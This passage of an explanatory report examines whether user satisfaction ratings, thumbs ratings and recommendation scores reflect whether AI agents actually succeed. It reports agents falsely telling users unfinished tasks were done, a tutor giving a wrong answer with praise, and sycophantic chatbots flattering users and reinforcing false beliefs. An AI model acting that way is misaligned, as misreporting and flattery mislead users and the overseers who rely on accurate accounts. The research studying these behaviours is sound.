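If two successes are rated 6 and 4 and two failures are rated 5 and 3, the success has the higher rating in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ratings would give 1 and random ones 0.5. Unlike the 57.5%, the AUC doesn't depend on how many tasks failed. The three raters' AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

Besides satisfaction, the raters scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back. None of these scores correlated more than weakly with success, and 63% of the conversations they rated helpful had failed.

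The raters did notice some differences in quality. They gave the eight working versions of the agent an average of about 4.2 and the four broken ones about 3.3, even though they liked the version that stopped mid-task. Their ratings still didn't track success overall, so within the working versions they probably rated failed conversations higher than successful ones. This might be because some tasks require the agent to turn the customer down, which passes the check but makes the chat disappointing.

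### Why a judge with the tool calls did better

In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, the model acting as the shopper saw only the messages, while the LLM judge, acting as a supervisor, also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. Both rated the 25 agents' conversations, which had a lower failure rate than the people's 150 conversations.

| Rater | Failures among conversations rated 5 or more | Base rate | AUC |
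|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Model as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Model as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The supervisor model accepted about 53% of the successful conversations and 20% of the failed ones, so its verdicts were informative about whether the task had succeeded. In one failed conversation, an airline customer asked for the total of some gift cards and certificates and for a new booking in the cheapest business class. The agent got the booking wrong, but the customer thanked it warmly. The shopper gave the chat 7 out of 7, while the supervisor gave it 1.

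Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that what a judge can see matters more than how capable the judge is. That is plausible, but the shopper and the supervisor also had different instructions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from seeing the tool calls. Seeing the calls also isn't always enough. In the T-shirt conversation, where one order never changed, the supervisor saw every call and still gave the agent 7 out of 7.

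Of the conversations that satisfied the shopper, 24.1% of the retail ones and 62.1% of the airline ones had failed. Airline failures may be harder to notice, or the agents may have failed more airline tasks. We can't tell these explanations apart without the overall failure rate for each type of task.

The same problem affects a test in which a different model played the customer. The share of satisfying conversations in which the agent had failed the task rose from 52.9% to 69.8%. Bodhwani and colleagues compare both figures with a limit of 20%, which they consider lenient, and conclude that the gap between satisfaction and success isn't due to one simulated customer. But the agents failed 68% of these tasks with the original customer and 79% with the new one. Failure was less common than average in satisfying conversations with either customer, so the simulated customers' ratings were a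 little informative. The claim that satisfaction is no guide to success depends mainly on the three human raters' scores.

Ratings also depended on the customer's personality. Bodhwani and colleagues gave the simulated customers six personalities. The agent completed 38% of tasks for both anxious and skeptical customers, but the shopper's ratings of the two groups' conversations differed by 1.2 points out of 7. Two companies with equally good agents could therefore get quite different scores because their customers differ.

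### People who took part in the conversation

The main weakness of this study, for our question, is that the raters weren't the customers. The three raters read chats between an agent and a simulated customer. They hadn't ordered the T-shirts and would never receive the wrong ones. They were told to rate how it felt to be served and weren't asked whether the task was done. The study therefore measured observers' approval, while a company surveys customers who know what they wanted and may later find out whether they got it.

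A smaller part of the study uses ratings from the people who held the conversations. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 107 people chat with nine language models to get help with a maths problem or to write a document. Participants rated each conversation from 1 to 10 as soon as it ended, and those doing maths also submitted a final answer.

Bodhwani and colleagues used 50 of the maths conversations. Participants had rated 31 of them 8 or higher out of 10, and 12 of those (38.7%) had ended with a wrong answer. In one conversation, the learner had to work out how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 in total, but then told the learner that the answer was 165 and added "Well done!" The learner rated the conversation 10. The praise may have raised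 the rating, but a learner who needs a tutor will also find it hard to notice the tutor's mistakes.

Bodhwani and colleagues again compare the failure rate with their 20% limit, not with the share of wrong answers in all 50 conversations. The 38.7% shows that people often give high ratings to tutoring that leaves them with a wrong answer, but not whether wrong answers were less common after high ratings than after low ones.

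Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing a company's "did this solve your problem?" question. When a conversation failed τ-bench's automatic check, their 451 participants called it successful 70.6% of the time. When a conversation passed, they called it unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time.

The agent passed the check in 63.6% of conversations with people. For every 1,000 conversations, participants would therefore call about 426 of the 636 passes and 257 of the 364 failures successful. The user-reported success rate would be 68%, which is close to the true 64% only by coincidence. If people judged other agents the same way, users would report a 71% success rate for an agent that never passed the check and 67% for one that always passed.

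Zhou and colleagues mostly blame the check for the disagreement. It accepts only one final state of the database, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem another way, and later audits found errors in some of the tasks. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret the same kind of disagreement as evidence that people are misled. Both are probably right about some conversations. A customer whose order never changed is wrong to call the task done. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from how the survey classified refusals. If the check passed a refusal, a participant who answered that policy had ruled out the request could agree with that result but would seem to be calling a success a failure.

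Someone would have to review the disputed conversations one by one to find out how often each side was right. Until then, this experiment shows only that people's verdicts are a poor guide to the check's verdicts, not necessarily to actual success. The participants were also playing a role, so they had less reason than real customers to read the agent's messages closely, and they would get no card statement later to check the outcome against.

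Another problem is that agents succeed at different rates with simulated customers than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in four countries do 18 τ-bench shopping tasks of varying difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with one. The failure rates in Bodhwani and colleagues' study could therefore be quite different with real customers, which would also change the share of satisfying conversations that failed.

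### Before and after checking the result

The customers in these experiments never saw the finished work. In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues tested the effect of showing it to simulated users. The users rated the agent at delivery, when they could see its final message and the browser tabs it had left open. For tasks that change a website, such as placing an order or sending a message, they rated it again after seeing what had changed on the site.

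Users were much better at telling whether a task was done after checking. The share of failed tasks they thought were done fell from 56% at delivery to 27% after checking. Their average satisfaction with failed tasks fell from 3.55 to 2.39 out of 5, and the AUC of their ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.76.

In the earlier formula, b falls from 0.56 to 0.27. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks and users recognise 90% of its successes, a survey at delivery would give a success rate of 76%, and one sent after users had checked the work would give 65%.

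Some of this improvement isn't real, because the automatic check counts an agent as failing when it stops before the final step, even if the user asked it to. Li and colleagues looked separately at 343 runs that scored worse than the same model had with the original, impersonal request:

| Type of failure | Runs | Users who thought it was done at delivery | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped where the user had asked | 138 | 62% | 7% |
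| Other failure, accurately reported | 130 | 41% | 24% |
| Other failure, misreported | 75 | 55% | 33% |

Users who had asked for a draft were right to be satisfied when they received it. When they checked, they saw that nothing had been sent. Their instructions still contained the original goal, so nearly all said the task wasn't done. Without these runs, checking reduces the share of failures that users accepted from 46% to 27%, a smaller but still useful improvement.

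The lower rows show how much users rely on the agent's own account. Users were more likely to accept a failure if the final message misreported the outcome, even after they had seen the site. Among failures on this kind of task, the final message misreported the outcome in 6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs and 39% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. At delivery, users thought 58% of Claude's failed tasks and 68% of DeepSeek's were done. Because b varies between agents, a survey at delivery can rank two agents wrongly when their true success rates are close.

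Even after checking, users accepted about a quarter of the failures they hadn't asked for. Some users may have overlooked a missing detail, and in other cases the automatic check may have been wrong. Li and colleagues describe one run that passed because the check covered only the search criteria, although the agent never sent the link the original task required.

A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played all these users. To test its ratings, two human annotators rated the runs for 22 of the 74 tasks. At delivery, they gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user 37% of the time and came within one point 78% and 80% of the time, respectively. Agreement within one point fell to 65% for the ratings after checking, which is a problem for the main result because it depends on those ratings. The simulated users were also inconsistent. The cautious user gave 5 out of 5 to an agent that stopped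 before sending a job offer, but gave 2 to another agent that did much the same, because the user still wanted to hire someone.

The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. It would be surprising if seeing what the agent had done made people worse at judging whether it had finished the task. But real customers may benefit less from the evidence than the simulated ones, who got it automatically. A real customer has to open the order page or wait for the card statement, and many won't bother.

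The study also bears on how well observers can stand in for users. Another copy of GPT-5.6-terra, which hadn't taken part in the conversation, rated how well the agent had served the user. Although it could see the original instruction and the agent's actions, its AUC was only 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the users at delivery. Bodhwani and colleagues' three observers may therefore have done somewhat worse than the customers themselves would have. The result also gives reason to doubt that their supervisor model did better only because it could see the agent's actions. This outside judge could see them too, but it was told to assess the service the user had received.

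### Perceived and measured speed

Companies also ask users how much time an AI system has saved them. That is harder to judge than whether a refund arrived, because users never see how long the same task would have taken without the system.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' estimates of this impact with the results of a randomised trial. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each task. When they were, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

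| Effect of allowing AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, an error of about 40 percentage points. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what they believed. Experts in economics and machine learning did no better, predicting that AI would reduce completion time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

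These experienced people could see their finished code, which other developers usually reviewed before it went into the project. Their mistake was in comparing the work with work they hadn't seen, not in judging whether it was done. Doing the tasks barely changed their forecast.

The measured task times were also self-reported by the developers. Becker and colleagues trusted those reports and also collected screen recordings. The reports were good enough to reveal a slowdown that the same developers missed when they estimated the overall effect. People may be fairly reliable when they report something specific they have just done, but unable to say what difference the AI made.

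The measured slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Ten developers from the original study took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and 47 new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely the tasks where AI helps most. METR considers the data too unreliable to estimate the size of the speedup and is redesigning the study.

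People who feel faster with AI therefore probably are faster now, but they may still exaggerate the gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, since people use AI for quick extra tasks that don't matter much.

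Seven respondents claimed in at least two answers that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. None of this shows how far off the typical answer is. METR knows of only one study that measured perceived and actual gains in the same people on the same scale, the 2025 trial of 16 developers.

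### When to ask

When the user can see the whole result at once, as with a letter, waiting adds little. But one person's rating is a weak signal. When two participants in Dou and colleagues' study wrote about the same topic with the same model, their ratings of the finished documents differed 74% of the time, and by more than one point out of ten in 42.5% of cases. The two documents weren't identical, so both participants may have been right. A company needs many ratings before it can draw any conclusions about the agent.

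Users have to check refunds, order changes and most code changes to know whether they were done, so the timing of the survey matters most for these tasks. But a later survey may get fewer answers, and customers who have found a mistake may be the most eager to reply.

The company could also put the evidence in the survey, much as Li and colleagues did for their simulated users. The shop could show Mei Davis the order record, with the item returned, the amount and the card, and ask whether this is what Davis wanted, rather than whether the problem was solved. Davis could then spot the wrong card immediately. The answer would also show whether the recorded outcome was the one the customer had in mind, which a database check can't do. The survey should include an answer for people who asked the agent to stop early, so that they don't have to call a good draft a failure or an unsent offer done.

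When the result appears only later, delaying the survey helps only if something reveals the result in the meantime, such as a crash or an exam. The learner who thought the players made 165 passes could have gone on believing it for months, and would probably have given the same 10 out of 10 in a later survey. Giving the learner one more problem to solve alone would have tested the tutoring better.

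Users can't see how much time the agent saved, however long the company waits. They can record how long a task took with the agent, but someone still has to measure how long similar tasks take without it.

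## Whether agreeable answers earn higher ratings

Two agents can do the same work and still get different ratings because one of them tells users what they want to hear. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks, and users report success on 90% of the tasks it completes and 40% of the tasks it fails. Its published success rate is 70%. If more agreeable wording raises both reporting rates by 5 points, the published rate rises to 75%. Without the change in wording, the agent would have to complete 10 more tasks in every 100 to reach 75%.

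Experiments on sycophancy give some evidence on whether agreeable wording raises user ratings. Most of them use chatbots that give advice or discuss opinions, so the results apply more to agents that do similar work than to other agents.

### Choosing between two replies

The early evidence comes from preference data, which record which of two replies people preferred and which companies use to train chatbots. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from a collection published by Anthropic on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They used logistic regression to see which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. People also tended to prefer truthful replies, and no single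 feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about 6%.

The researchers also tested whether people prefer agreement to truth. For each of 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers saw one reply that agreed with a mistaken user and another that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions harder to recognise as false. They couldn't look anything up, and the agreeable replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so when they chose the wrong reply, it was probably because they couldn't tell which was right, not because they enjoyed being agreed with.

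Corrections seem to earn higher ratings when they give reasons. A model that Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences rated the agreeable reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, but it usually rated a correction with reasons above the agreeable reply.

Agreeing with a user is often right, so a preference for agreeable replies isn't always a preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, separated agreement from flattery by having a language model grade how far each reply in three collections agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The remaining pairs were ties.

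| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time when two replies differed in agreeableness. Much of that preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved it, which weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery.

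The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims, which include claims about the user's dealings with other people, is the most worrying because the voters were judging answers to their own questions. They therefore resemble customers rating an agent more than paid annotators do. The gap in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did, although in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. However, the two replies in Chatbot Arena usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

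### Advice about a quarrel

A customer who rates an agent usually sees one reply and has nothing to compare it with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had reported two of the three.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

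| Rating, compared with the critical version | Imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The first column covers 804 people. In the other imagined-dispute experiment, which also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI, rated quality rose by about 15%.

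After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable version considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. That doesn't prove they got worse advice, since nobody knew who was at fault in those real conflicts. The imagined disputes could be checked against the forum's verdict, although that is only one community's opinion.

The size of the rating difference depends heavily on what the agreeable chatbot is compared with. For their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would deploy an assistant like that. The 9% difference could come from people liking praise, disliking condemnation, or both, and the study had no neutral chatbot to separate these effects. The researchers found that people often read neutral replies as quiet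 approval.

Cheng and colleagues also found that participants rated the quality of the same reply 0.64 points higher on a 7-point scale when told that a person had written it. This was more than the 0.46-point difference between the agreeable and critical versions in the live chat. A company might therefore raise its agent's ratings just by giving it a human name and photograph, at least among users who believe they are talking to a person.

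### A penalty for disagreement

An experiment needs an ordinary assistant as a baseline to distinguish a reward for flattery from a penalty for disagreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), two Duke University researchers, included one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They made four assistants from the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. They told another, the objective assistant, to judge claims on their merits and respectfully hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told the third to be mildly sycophantic and the fourth to be strongly sycophantic.

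The researchers first tested the assistants without human participants. In one test, an assistant answered a question and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a wrong or different answer. Then 200 people each discussed three topics (content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the assistants and rated it on scales from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table show how much higher each assistant scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

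| Assistant | Validated the user | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Unmodified | 78% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

In the table, ratings rise from the objective assistant to the unmodified one, then stay about level for the two sycophantic assistants. Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the unmodified one on respect, satisfaction or trust. This suggests that people marked the objective assistant down for disagreeing with them but did not rate assistants higher for more flattery.

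One could also say that agreement raises ratings only up to a point, which the unmodified assistant had already reached by validating users 78% of the time. Either way, for a company that starts with an ordinary model, making the agent more flattering does not raise average user satisfaction, but making it argue more lowers it, here from 4.41 to 3.76 before adjustment.

Lenient rating may also hide a small increase in scores from flattery. Someone who gives an ordinary chatbot 5 out of 5 cannot rate a more flattering one higher, and an average of 4.41 means that many people were near the top of the scale. With only about 50 people per assistant, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a point.

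People gave lower ratings to an assistant that was more accurate in the test with simulated pressure. But they rated it in discussions of questions that have no agreed answer, and they didn't see the errors that the other assistants made in the test. The results therefore don't show that people prefer wrong answers.

Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. Two other findings suggest that content matters more than manner. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warmer, more human writing style had no significant effect on rated quality. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust. But a tactful agent may avoid some of the penalty for disagreeing, as doctors can when they refuse a patient's request.

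### What people like about the agreeable version

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans each describe a personal situation and chat briefly about it with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which version they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

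Compared with people who picked the challenging version, those who picked the sycophantic version found their choice easier to talk to and were more likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective.

In another of their experiments, 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral version on different kinds of support. The differences below are in standard deviations:

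| Kind of support | Sycophantic minus neutral |
|---|---|
| Validation and recognition of strengths | 0.73 |
| Understanding and care | 0.54 |
| Confidence about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07, not significant |

Users seem to have rewarded agreement here, which the Duke experiment didn't find. But the comparison was different, because Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model strip any validating language from their neutral version, making it less affirming than an ordinary chatbot. Both results make sense if people miss affirmation when an assistant offers none but want only a little.

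The effect of flattery on ratings also depends on the survey question. It may be small when a company asks whether users got useful information, but it will be large when the company asks whether they felt supported. Flattery can also raise ratings of helpfulness. In a three-week study with up to twelve conversations per person, participants rated conversations with the sycophantic version of the AI as more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one, and they reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep, so the agreement could have done some harm.

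### Thumbs ratings from ordinary use

People in these experiments knew they were in a study. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used ratings that people had given Claude in ordinary use. They had a language model classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and looked for conversations that could lead users to do one of three things:

- Believe something false, for example because Claude confirmed a story about people persecuting them.
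- Adopt a moral judgement that wasn't really their own.
- Act against their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written in full.

All three kinds of conversation got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgement. In the low-rated conversations, users often expressed regret, and some said of a message they had sent, "it wasn't me".

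As with refunds and code changes, users seem to rate a failure badly only once they recognise it. But part of the result is true almost by definition. The classifier found many of the harmful actions because users said they regretted them, and people who express regret to an assistant will tend to give it a thumbs-down.

The researchers could not tell how the same people would have rated a less agreeable answer. Users who ask an assistant to tell them what to do may rate generously in general. The pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't come only from people rating conversations about relationships more kindly than those about software. But the classifier made mistakes, and most users never press thumbs up or thumbs down. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, which might include a good answer as well as a harmful one.

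Even a strong preference for such conversations would barely change a company's overall rate. If they made up 5% of all rated conversations and got a thumbs-up rate 10 points higher than the rest, they would raise the overall rate by half a point.

### When users notice

Users often dislike sycophancy once they recognise it. In April 2025, a backlash led OpenAI to withdraw an overly agreeable ChatGPT update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the user discussions of ChatGPT it examined. Another 1.3% described a loss of trust. One user, annoyed by ChatGPT's habit of agreeing, wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation". Others liked the support, and some compared it to therapists' methods.

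*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who used chatbots for advice on health and relationships, also found divided opinions. Some participants called the chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me". Others valued the affirmation, often because they had nobody else to give it.

These are opinions about chatbots in general, and a person who objects to flattery can still give a high rating to a flattering answer that seems fair. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as they did the critical one. If users don't notice that an assistant is taking their side, their dislike of sycophancy won't affect the rating.

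The best evidence that extra flattery can lower ratings is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that the researchers had told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

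On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed somewhat less willing to use it in a later task, though the evidence was weaker.

This result only appears to conflict with Cheng and colleagues'. The comparison chatbot in the quarrel experiments condemned the user, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's was already fairly agreeable. Their participants also had a decision to make, often with money at stake, and each used both kinds of chatbot. They suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. The Duke ratings fit that idea, and lenient raters giving scores at the top of the scale can't explain why ratings fell.

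### Tasks with a right answer

Some decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had a correct answer. In the tax task, for example, participants earned a bonus if they came within $500 of the right amount. On these tasks, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less, though the difference between the two chatbots wasn't always statistically significant.

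People therefore rated the better chatbot as more useful, although the ratings cover all the decisions and not just those with a right answer. But the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they had chosen well. A company would have picked the chatbot that helped more if it had asked "How useful was this?", but the more sycophantic one if it had asked "How sure are you that you got it right?" The usual question, "Did this solve your problem?", may well be closer to the second, because it asks users to judge their own result.

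In the second Duke study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four assistants. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which assistant the writer had used. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between assistants. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings from the opinion discussions would have rejected the objective assistant, although people who used it wrote emails of similar quality.

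Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Checkable work may therefore not protect people from the problem.

These assistants only talked, and there is little direct evidence on agents that issue refunds, change code or make bookings. Bodhwani and colleagues showed that people's ratings of customer-service agents didn't track success, but they didn't show whether agreeableness was the reason.

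The effect is probably smaller for most such agents, because many requests give them nothing to disagree with. Someone who wants to move a flight to Tuesday has no opinion for the agent to endorse. Suppose satisfaction falls by 0.64 points, as in the Duke experiment, whenever an agent has to contradict or refuse a user. If that happens in 10% of conversations, the average falls by 0.06, which is about the size of the insignificant difference between the two support bots in Stoianov and colleagues' trial. If a financial advice agent had to contradict half its users, its average would fall by 0.32. These figures are rough because the 0.64 comes from whole discussions, not single refusals.

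The effect of agreeable answers on ratings can be small on average but large in the conversations that matter most, those in which the agent should refuse. A shop could check for this by reporting the ratings from those conversations separately.

Coding agents have more to disagree about. A programmer may insist on a plan that the agent has good reason to think will fail. If the agent goes along with it, the conversation will be pleasant and the failure may not appear until later. If the agent objects, the programmer can test the objection by running the code, which nobody in the quarrel experiments could do. Disagreement should therefore lower the rating less, but only if the programmer rates the agent after the test.

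An agent can also please users by reporting that the work is finished when it isn't. The sycophancy experiments don't cover this, but Li and colleagues' simulated users were more likely to accept a failed task when the agent's final message misreported the outcome. A company could measure how much its ratings depend on wording by keeping the agent's actions the same and randomly varying only the tone of its last message. Any difference in reported success would then come from the wording.

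## Whether recommendation scores predict what customers do

Some companies judge their AI agents by asking users how likely they are to recommend the company and turning the answers into a net promoter score (NPS). Supporters of the score say it predicts what customers will do next, and therefore how fast the company will grow. This claim is easier to test than most claims about user ratings because researchers can check it against sales figures.

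### One question instead of many

The consultant Fred Reichheld claimed in a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, "The One Number You Need to Grow", that a company's growth can be predicted by asking customers how likely they would be to recommend it to a friend. Bain & Company's *One number to grow* (2005) restates the claim for managers: by asking this question, "you can predict how fast your firm will grow relative to its competitors".

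Bain argues that people who recommend a company put their own reputation at risk, so they do it only if they are intensely loyal, and their friends then become new customers. It considers repeat purchases a weaker sign of loyalty, because a traveller may keep using an airline only because it has the most flights to a particular city. It also rejects satisfaction scores, saying they don't consistently correlate with customers' behaviour or with growth.

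Bain and Satmetrix, a survey software company, built a database of recommendation scores for 400 companies in more than a dozen industries. They found that in most of these industries, companies with more enthusiastic customers grew faster than their competitors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* reports that, on average, a score 12 points higher went with twice the growth rate, though industries differed a lot.

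Bain's main example doesn't fit the claim very well. Enterprise Rent-A-Car asked customers to rate their rental and say how likely they were to rent from the company again. Enterprise didn't ask whether they would recommend it. It gave branches credit only for top ratings, so its measure was a satisfaction score with a strict cut-off.

### What the three groups hide

The score is the percentage of "promoters" (9 or 10) minus the percentage of "detractors" (0 to 6), with "passives" (7 or 8) counted in neither group. Suppose half of one company's customers answer 10 and the other half answer 0, while all of a second company's customers answer 7 or 8. Both companies score zero, even though the first has a serious problem with half its customers and the second's are fairly content but not enthusiastic.

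The cut-offs also determine which improvements raise the score. If one customer in ten moves from 0 to 6, the average answer rises by 0.6 but the score stays the same. If one in ten moves from 8 to 9, the average rises by 0.1 but the score rises by 10 points.

Grouping the answers affects sampling error too. Count each promoter as +1, each passive as 0 and each detractor as −1. If P and D are the shares of promoters and detractors in a random sample of n answers, then

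standard error = 100 × √((P + D − (P − D)²) ÷ n)

If a survey of 400 customers finds 50% promoters and 20% detractors, the recommendation score is +30, with a standard error of 3.9 points. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. Two surveys of this size need to differ by about 11 points before the change is statistically significant, so a rise from 30 to 36 may be noise.

Dawes (2023), in *The Net Promoter Score*, warns that this way of counting makes scores vary more than average answers do, both between brands and from one survey to the next. In Dutch data from *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention* (de Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel, 2015), the standard deviation was 21% of the scale's length for the 0-to-10 answers and 35% after grouping. For the same number of answers, grouping therefore makes the margin of error about 1.6 times as wide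 relative to the scale.

Some of that extra movement reflects real change, because the grouping also magnifies an improvement that moves many people from 8 to 9. The grouping therefore makes the score more volatile, but not necessarily a worse predictor.

### Growth before the survey and after it

The research firm MeasuringU points out a basic flaw in Reichheld's published evidence, which compared scores from 2001 and 2002 with growth from 1999 to 2002. High scores might have predicted growth, but customers might also have liked companies that were already doing well.

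MeasuringU looked up later results for the same companies, in seven industries, using old annual reports and press releases. On average, the scores explained 38% of the variation in growth over the next two years and 30% over four years, compared with the original figure of 76% for past growth. The two-year figure ranged from 8% for American airlines to 76% for British supermarkets.

This is the best evidence for Reichheld's claim, since 38% would be a lot for a single survey question. But MeasuringU warns that these were probably the industries where the score performed best. Reichheld published data on only 40 companies, and no outsider has been able to analyse the full set.

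Growth also tends to persist, so a score that merely reflects last year's success will seem to predict this year's. Dawes cites a study by Mecredy, Wright and Feetham of business customers in New Zealand, in which the score correlated with past, present and future revenue. This result would be expected if satisfied customers and growth simply go together, but it doesn't rule out an effect of recommendations. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the score improves a forecast that already uses past growth.

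### Against satisfaction

Reichheld also said that the recommendation question works better than satisfaction does. Keiningham and colleagues (2007) tested this with more than 15,500 interviews about 21 Norwegian firms, comparing several survey measures with changes in revenue. MeasuringU, which counts 17 firms in the comparison, gives the correlations:

| Industry | Recommendation score | Best measure |
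|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.40 | The recommendation score |
| Petrol stations | −0.45 | Share giving the top two satisfaction ratings, 0.84 |
| Home furnishings | −0.12 | Share giving the top satisfaction rating, 0.99 |
| Security systems | 0.86 | Share giving the top two recommendation answers, slightly higher |
| Transport | 0.08 | Intention to buy again, 0.14 |

The recommendation score's average correlation was 0.15. Keiningham and colleagues also used Reichheld's published data for three industries and found that a national satisfaction index did about as well as the recommendation score.

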